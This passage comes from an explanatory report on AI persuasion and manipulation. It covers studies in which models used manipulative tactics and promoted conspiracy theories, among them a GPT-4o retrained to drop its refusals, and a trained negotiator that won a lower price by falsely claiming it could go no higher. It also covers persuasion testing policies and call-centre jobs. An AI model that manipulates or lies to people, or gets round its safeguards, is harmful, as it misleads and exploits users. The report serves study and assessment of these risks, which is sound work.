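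Disagreement of this kind was common. The AI judge was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human raters on only 57 percent of a set chosen to include difficult cases. In a small additional check, experts' agreement was 0.15 with the AI judge and −0.05 with laypeople on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The number of manipulative tactics found depends heavily on who is judging, so an assessor should publish the definitions and report the disputed cases separately.

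### What a model does when asked and unasked

The Google DeepMind study tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topic was a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group's model had the same kind of goal but was instructed not to deceive or invent anything. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

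In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained at least one of the eight tactics when it had instructions to use them, and 8.8 percent when it didn't. The model still had a hidden goal without those instructions, so the lower figure isn't quite a spontaneous rate. In a separate test with simulated people, the model was only supposed to help the user decide, and the AI judge flagged a tactic in 1.9 percent of replies. The judge's results on clear examples imply that it wrongly flagged about 5 percent of harmless replies, so these could all be false alarms.

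Using more tactics didn't reliably make the model more successful. Among people who began on the other side of a policy question, 49 percent switched after talking to the model with manipulative instructions, 46 percent after talking to it without them, and 31 percent after reading the cards. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less change of mind, though the researchers didn't randomly assign individual tactics.

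The results for supplements were different, with 55 percent switching with manipulative instructions and 41 percent without. The researchers conclude that the frequency of manipulation doesn't consistently predict its success, but they counted tactics only in the policy conversations. The model may have manipulated people effectively about supplements, but it may also have gained from being free to make things up, since only the version without manipulative instructions was told not to.

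### Persuading people of conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again.

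A model that refuses to argue for a conspiracy theory may still be able to do it well if someone bypasses its safeguards. Costello and colleagues therefore began with a version of GPT-4o that the research group FAR.AI had retrained to refuse almost nothing. The table shows the results for models instructed to promote the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried (%) | False claims (%) | Average change in belief (points) |
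|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97 | 26.5 | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97 | 22.8 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 85 | 5.9 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 40.7 | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94 | 82.1 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88 | 88.6 | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 3.6 | −14.0 |

Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference, because the standard version nearly always complied when told to promote a conspiracy theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, so its score reflects whether it complied. Only a test of GPT-5.2 without safeguards could measure how well it would promote a conspiracy theory.

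A model retrained not to refuse isn't a perfect substitute for the original, since retraining can change more than its willingness to comply. The standard GPT-4o had no reason to refuse to argue against conspiracy theories, but when both versions did so, 11.8 percent of the retrained model's claims were false, compared with 4.5 percent of the standard model's. The retrained model also wrote about a third less.

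Models' willingness to persuade also depends on the topic. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and Godbout, 2025) introduced a test that counts attempts to persuade a simulated person, whether or not they succeed. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models almost never tried to persuade on extreme topics such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. But Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories in 97 percent of conversations, so a model's restraint on the most extreme topics is weak evidence that it will show restraint on milder ones.

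The share of false claims was a poor guide to how far people moved. Gemini made more than twice as large a share of false claims as Claude, but its effect was no larger. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims did reduce its effect, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in the 15 percent of conversations where it didn't try to promote the theory, which implies a rise of about 7.8 points in the rest:

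0.85 × 7.8 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5

A model can therefore mislead people while saying almost nothing false, by picking out suspicious facts and leaving out the innocent explanation. Psychologists call this paltering. A fact-checker who scores each claim separately would pass such a conversation, so the assessor also needs to check whether the conclusion is true. Costello and colleagues did this with an automated check, by which 91 percent of the participants' theories were false.

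No group discussed a neutral topic, though earlier experiments of this kind found almost no change in such groups. The participants were also undecided, so the results don't show that a model could convince someone who firmly rejects a theory. Participants were more cautious in public than in private. The share who said they would post something in favour of the theory rose by only 8.8 percentage points after they talked to Claude, which could be due to chance.

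### Undoing the effect

Everyone who had talked to a model promoting a theory went through a debriefing. They first read that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood. Then they talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and the first model's instructions and rebutted each false claim.

In the experiment with the retrained GPT-4o, the debriefing lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 percent after a conversation with the standard GPT-4o, then fell to 10 percent after the debriefing.

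That is encouraging, but people gave the last rating right after hearing that the researchers had misled them, when it would be awkward to go on believing. Costello and colleagues didn't ask again weeks later. The first conversation had also slightly raised belief in other conspiracy theories, but the final rating covered only the one discussed. An assessor who repeats the experiment should ask about the other theories after the debriefing and again a month later.

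### Developers' and governments' tests

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its tests for severe risks, OpenAI rated models from low to critical on persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. Its persuasion tests included the comparison with arguments from Reddit and one called MakeMePay, in which a model playing a con artist tried to get money out of another model. MakeMePay had the usual weakness of tests on simulated people, because the target model lost nothing by giving away imaginary money.

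In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework tracks three other kinds of capability, so it sets no level of persuasive skill that would require extra safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out this change. OpenAI said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Investigations find misuse only after it has started, whereas a test before release could give a warning.

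By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety policy in September 2025. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to contribute to severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April, still calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

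Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the test behind the decision to release that model. Of the 610 people in Britain who took part, 421 chatted with a Gemini model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while the other 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro changed more minds than the cards on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the company concluded that the new model was well short of the threshold.

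Google DeepMind didn't publish the score that would have triggered an alert, so outsiders can't check how far below it Gemini 3 Pro scored. The comparison between the two models is also weak. If about 210 people talked to each, then by the rule of thumb for persuasion trials, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 percentage points or more in the share of people who did something like sign a petition. Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and found few overtly harmful replies, but manipulation often isn't overt.

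The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has mainly studied persuasion. Its researchers worked on the trial with championship debaters and on *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. In that study, the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. This raises a concern about manipulation, but the main outcome was still how much people's views changed. The institute isn't a regulator, so its results don't set binding limits for developers.

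The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring companies to assess manipulation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they must write scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world. The code is voluntary, as its chairs explain on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, but it gives makers of the most advanced models a way to meet their legal duties. A company that follows it must assess manipulation even if its own policy omits it. However, each provider judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so two companies could reach opposite decisions from the same result.

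### Consent, stakes and transcripts

Informed consent is awkward here because people who know exactly how a chatbot will try to manipulate them are harder to manipulate. Costello and colleagues told participants beforehand that some information might be inaccurate, without saying what. Google DeepMind's researchers concealed more, inventing the charities, investment funds and supplements in their study and stopping participants from leaving the browser window to look them up. At the end, everyone watched a video explaining the study and had to pass a quiz on it. People who quit halfway miss this explanation, so an assessor should get permission at the start to send it later.

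The stakes were small too. In the policy conversations, people could give up some or all of a bonus of £3, $3 or 180 rupees, and 15 percent of those who talked to the model did so, compared with 12 percent of those who read the cards. But the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. No ethics committee should let researchers cause such harm, so experiments have to stop short of what the law is mainly meant to prevent.

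Publishing transcripts lets other people check the count of tactics and argue about the difficult cases. Costello and colleagues put all their conversations online, which was reasonable for discussions of the moon landing but would be wrong for conversations in which people describe their debts or marriages. An assessor can let a few outside raters read those transcripts under a confidentiality agreement and publish the raters' scores.

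### Long relationships and large losses

A widower who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year may do things for it that no stranger could get him to do in ten minutes. Google DeepMind's researchers say they didn't test settings such as companionship, romance and mental health, and they didn't look specifically at vulnerable people. It would be unethical to run an experiment that manipulated lonely people for a year.

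A company could study manipulation by removing it from a companion app that already uses it. If the app sends messages that make users feel guilty about logging off, the company could stop them for a random half of users, then compare how much each group spends and how often its members see friends. Nobody would face more pressure than before, and the company should stop the messages for everyone as soon as they appear to do harm. This would measure the effect of one tactic on users who already have a relationship with the companion.

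Large losses are harder to study. The share of people who give up part of a £3 bonus doesn't predict how many would hand over £30,000. People asked for that much might become suspicious or ask a relative for advice, but a swindler can also spend months preparing them for the request. Fraud investigators could use victims' messages and bank records to compare losses in scams run by chatbots with those in scams run by people. The comparison would miss victims who were too ashamed to report the fraud or still don't know about it.

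## Why these skills are hard to train and to hand over

When a language model learns to write code, a computer can score its work. If the task is to sort a list of names, software can run the model's program on a hundred lists within seconds and count how many it sorts correctly. Developers use such scores in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

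A wage negotiation is much harder to learn from. The union's negotiator may wait months for a settlement, and the result depends on things she doesn't control, such as whether the company has just lost a big order. She never finds out how much more the employer would have paid, so a poor deal may look like a good one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

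### What one changed mind can teach

Say that 30 percent of people donate when a hospice canvasser gives her usual talk. She wonders whether to add a story about her grandmother, and thinks it equally likely that the story makes no difference or that it raises the share to 33 percent. She tells it once, and the listener donates. The probability that the story works is now

0.33 / (0.33 + 0.30) = 52.4 percent

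It was 50 percent before, so the donation taught her almost nothing. Any of the dozens of other sentences in the talk might have persuaded the listener, or the listener might have donated anyway.

She could test the story by telling it in a random half of her conversations. By the rule of thumb for persuasion trials, she would need about 3,800 conversations with the story and 3,800 without it. A career of 10,000 conversations, typical of the canvassers in the British trial, is enough for one such test.

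A company with a popular chatbot can collect that many conversations quickly, so noise makes training expensive but not impossible. Delay and secrecy are harder to overcome, because collecting more conversations doesn't make results arrive sooner or reveal the other side's limit.

### Training on conversations with people

The best evidence that developers can train persuasion comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the study with nearly 77,000 participants. Its three experiments covered 707 political issues and measured opinions just before and after each conversation, which avoided most of the delay.

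The researchers tried two kinds of training on open models. The first taught the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This made them only 0.3 percentage points more persuasive, which could be due to chance. The canvasser's problem may explain this. Some of those conversations probably went well because the person was easy to persuade, and a model that copies them also copies remarks that had no effect.

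For the second method, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model to predict how persuasive a conversation would be from what the two sides had written so far. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness. This added 2.3 points. A small Llama model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their replies varied less and gave the software less to choose from.

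Models also moved people more when prompted to use facts and evidence (10.6 points) than when told only to be as persuasive as they could (8.3 points). Making models larger helped less than changing their later training. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

No version of personalisation added more than 1 point. In the most elaborate one, the model that chose the replies had the person's initial opinion, her reasons for it, and details such as her age and party. If the best reply varied greatly from person to person, this should have helped more.

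Making a model more persuasive could greatly reduce its accuracy. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. When its prompt asked for facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that combining the most effective methods would produce an effect of 15.9 points, with 30 percent of claims inaccurate. Across all their conditions, the average effect was 9.4 points, with an average of 16 percent of claims inaccurate.

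False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims, since the training rewarded changing people's opinions and had no penalty for factual errors. A developer could add such a penalty, but it would only work as well as the fact-checking it relied on.

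The study shows that a model can be trained to persuade, at least in short typed conversations. It doesn't show how to train for lasting influence. In a follow-up to the first experiment, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. A developer who wanted to reward lasting influence would have to wait a month for each result and get participants to return.

### Training negotiators against other models

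Fifty thousand negotiations with working claims handlers would be very expensive, so researchers usually train AI negotiators against other models. They can then set both sides' limits themselves, so they know the limits that human negotiators would keep secret. They can also repeat the same negotiation, which wouldn't work with a human claims handler, who would remember the first attempt. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a model attempted each negotiation eight times against GPT-4.1, and training favoured the attempts that did better than the others. The item and price limits were the same each time, so an attempt couldn't do better because of an easier item or a more generous limit.

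Models can also shorten the delay between a message and feedback on it. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that reads a simulated persuadee's beliefs from its internal probabilities after each message and rewards the persuader for any change. This worked better than rewarding only the final outcome. With people, a researcher would have to keep interrupting them to ask what they thought.

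Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mid-sized Qwen model to buy products from a copy of the untrained model. The reward for a deal was

reward = (buyer's budget − price) / |buyer's budget − seller's cost|

If the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, a price of $35 gives the buyer a reward of 0.75. The reward was 0 if talks failed and −1 if the buyer offered more than its budget. The buyer first learned to open very low, which drove sellers away. It then made more reasonable offers, and finally opened lower again while keeping the seller talking. On products it hadn't trained on, its average reward rose from 0.01 to 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4.

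The trained buyer also beat GPT-5.4 when GPT-5.4 was the seller, an opponent it had never faced. The paper reports a score of 0.41 for the trained buyer and 0.18 for GPT-5.4 as a buyer. However, it gives 0.41 as the average both for completed deals and for all attempts, which can't be right if a quarter of the talks failed. If 0.41 is the average for completed deals, the average for all attempts is about 0.31, still well above 0.18.

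In one sample negotiation, the trained buyer had a budget of $56. It opened at $10 and got the product for $30 by falsely saying that it could go no higher. The reward depended on the price and the budget, so a lie that lowered the price earned as much as a good argument would have. By the usual definitions, some of what this buyer learned is manipulation rather than negotiating skill.

Some of the models' weakness at bargaining may come from their training as assistants. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, point out that a model trained to be open and agreeable may reveal its client's private information and give in at the first sign of resistance. They trained a very small model on six kinds of task, including haggling, job offers and scheduling. As a buyer, the model opened below its target price 3 percent of the time before training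 and 78 percent afterwards. The trained model's average score across the six tasks was 0.627, about the same as GPT-5.1 (0.619) and GPT-5.2 (0.613).

What the small model learned from one task helped it mainly on tasks with a similar structure, and didn't help at all on tasks unlike any of the others. This is a reason to doubt that practice at haggling over second-hand goods would prepare a model for a wage dispute.

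Oh and colleagues tried to bring human judgment into the reward. Their MERIT score, which has a maximum of 3, combines the buyer's surplus, how far the price fell from the seller's first demand, and how closely the purchase matches what the buyer wanted. To weight these three parts, they had 180 people read pairs of negotiations between models and choose the better one in each pair. The combined score predicted these choices better than profit did (0.80 against 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing).

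Prompting six models with this score as a guide raised their average from 1.58 to 1.75 when a single product was for sale, and from 1.54 to 1.79 when they could switch between products. Some improvement is to be expected, since the same score was used to guide the models and to grade them. Training a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on the negotiations that people had preferred raised its score with several products from 0.99 to 1.46, and the share of talks that ended in a deal rose from 65 to 93 percent. With one product, its score stayed at 1.33.

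All the sellers in MERIT were models, and people only read the conversations. The trained model had learned from negotiations with GPT and Gemini models and did well against DeepSeek, so its skill carried over to an unfamiliar model. Negotiating with people is probably a bigger change. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers in customer service are more cooperative than real ones, and a negotiator that trains on easy opponents may learn tactics that work only on them.

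An assessor could measure how much of the model's gain carries over to people by having it negotiate with human sellers before and after training, on a website like the one Zhu and colleagues built for students. If training raises its pie share from 30 to 60 percent against models but only from 30 to 40 percent against people, a third of the gain has carried over.

### Skill and acceptance

A system can be skilled enough for a job and still not be allowed to do it. The Illinois judge's order against using AI to argue in her courtroom would apply however well the system argued. Lawmakers and courts grant legal standing, so improving a model isn't enough to secure it, though good test results might persuade them to change the rules. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) treats bans on AI legal advice as an example of protecting existing institutions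 at the expense of progress.

Improving a model doesn't make it accountable. A lawyer who lies to a judge may lose her licence and her income, but a model has no licence or income to lose. The company behind the model can accept liability instead, which may be enough for a disputed phone bill, where the customer already deals with a company rather than a particular clerk. But a defendant facing prison may want a person who will answer for mistakes.

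Reputation depends partly on training. The union negotiator's strike threat worked because she hadn't bluffed in ten years. A developer could train a model never to bluff for any client, but to believe its threat, the employer would also have to know which model it was facing and what the union had told it to do. Developers replace their models often, so a ten-year record would cover many different systems. Independent records of how each version behaved would help a model's credibility more than greater skill would.

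The human advantage in building relationships has a similar mixture of causes. Better memory would let a system recall what a supplier said about his daughter's exams three years ago. But the supplier may value a human buyer's visit because she gave up a day to make it, and a system that can talk to thousands of suppliers at once doesn't have to give up scarce time to talk to him.

Promises are the least certain case, because it isn't clear why borrowers so often broke promises they made to an AI debt collector. If the cause was clumsy conversation, newer voice models may already have fixed it. But if people feel less bound by a promise to a machine, a deposit or a signed contract might help more than fluent conversation.

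An assessor can measure people's acceptance of AI lawyers in money. The assessor could ask injured cyclists to choose between a human lawyer whose clients receive £40,000 on average and an AI lawyer whose clients receive more, varying the AI's figure at random between cyclists. If half of them still choose the human when the AI's average is £44,000, the typical cyclist would give up about £4,000 to have a human lawyer. Some may choose the human because they doubt the figures, so the assessor should also ask what settlement they expect from each lawyer.

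### Employment in call centres

Call centres provide some of the earliest evidence about jobs. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, reports that the number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The number fell year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest. It had not done so in any of the 62 earlier quarterly readings, which go back to 2009.

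In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office work until the release of ChatGPT. Since then it has stalled or fallen, while other white-collar employment has kept growing. That rules out a general slump in office work as the cause, but not a change specific to call centres, such as customers using apps instead of telephoning. Only 10.8 percent of call-centre workers who changed jobs moved into better-paid areas such as technical support or software. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

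In the Philippines, by contrast, contact centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist JC Punongbayan. One country can gain work while the world total shrinks, and AI may help it do so. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade between countries when technology makes language less of a barrier. Punongbayan warns that industry totals can't isolate the effect of AI, since hiring might have been stronger without it.

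Neither set of figures is a good test of the forecast that social skill protects jobs. Frey and Osborne rated telemarketers as high risk, so a fall in call-centre employment fits both their forecast and the view that social skill offers no protection. Figures for mediators or trial lawyers would test the forecast better.

A test score can't predict job losses alone, because employment also depends on how much of the work customers and managers let AI do, and on how much work there is. Imagine a call centre with 1,000 workers, where AI takes over 30 percent of the calls and helps staff resolve the remaining ones 15 percent faster. The 15 percent comes from a 2025 study of customer support that Punongbayan cites. If the number of calls stays the same, the centre needs

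1,000 × 0.7 / 1.15 ≈ 609 workers

If lower prices bring in 64 percent more calls, it needs all 1,000. The AI would score the same on a test of its telephone manner in both cases.

The 30 percent also depends on more than skill. The LessWrong post *where will call center workers go* says that customers strongly prefer to deal with people, and that a few companies dismissed their call-centre staff but soon rehired them. It attributes the rehiring mainly to technology that wasn't ready, so those cases may reflect the AI's lack of skill as much as customers' reluctance to deal with it. Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of AI's effects more than AI's capabilities do.

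They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. Their evidence concerns AI research, where expert reviewers rejected papers that AI agents had written. If the same applies to social skill, how easily results can be checked matters more than whether the work is technical or social. AI is already very good at changing people's opinions in conversation, which a survey can check within minutes. It may take years to find out whether a mediator has helped two business partners to go on working together.

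Automation can also affect how people learn these skills. Punongbayan points out that recruits traditionally start with the simpler tasks. If AI handles the easy calls, employers will still want people who can calm a furious customer, but fewer recruits will have had the chance to practise on simpler calls first.
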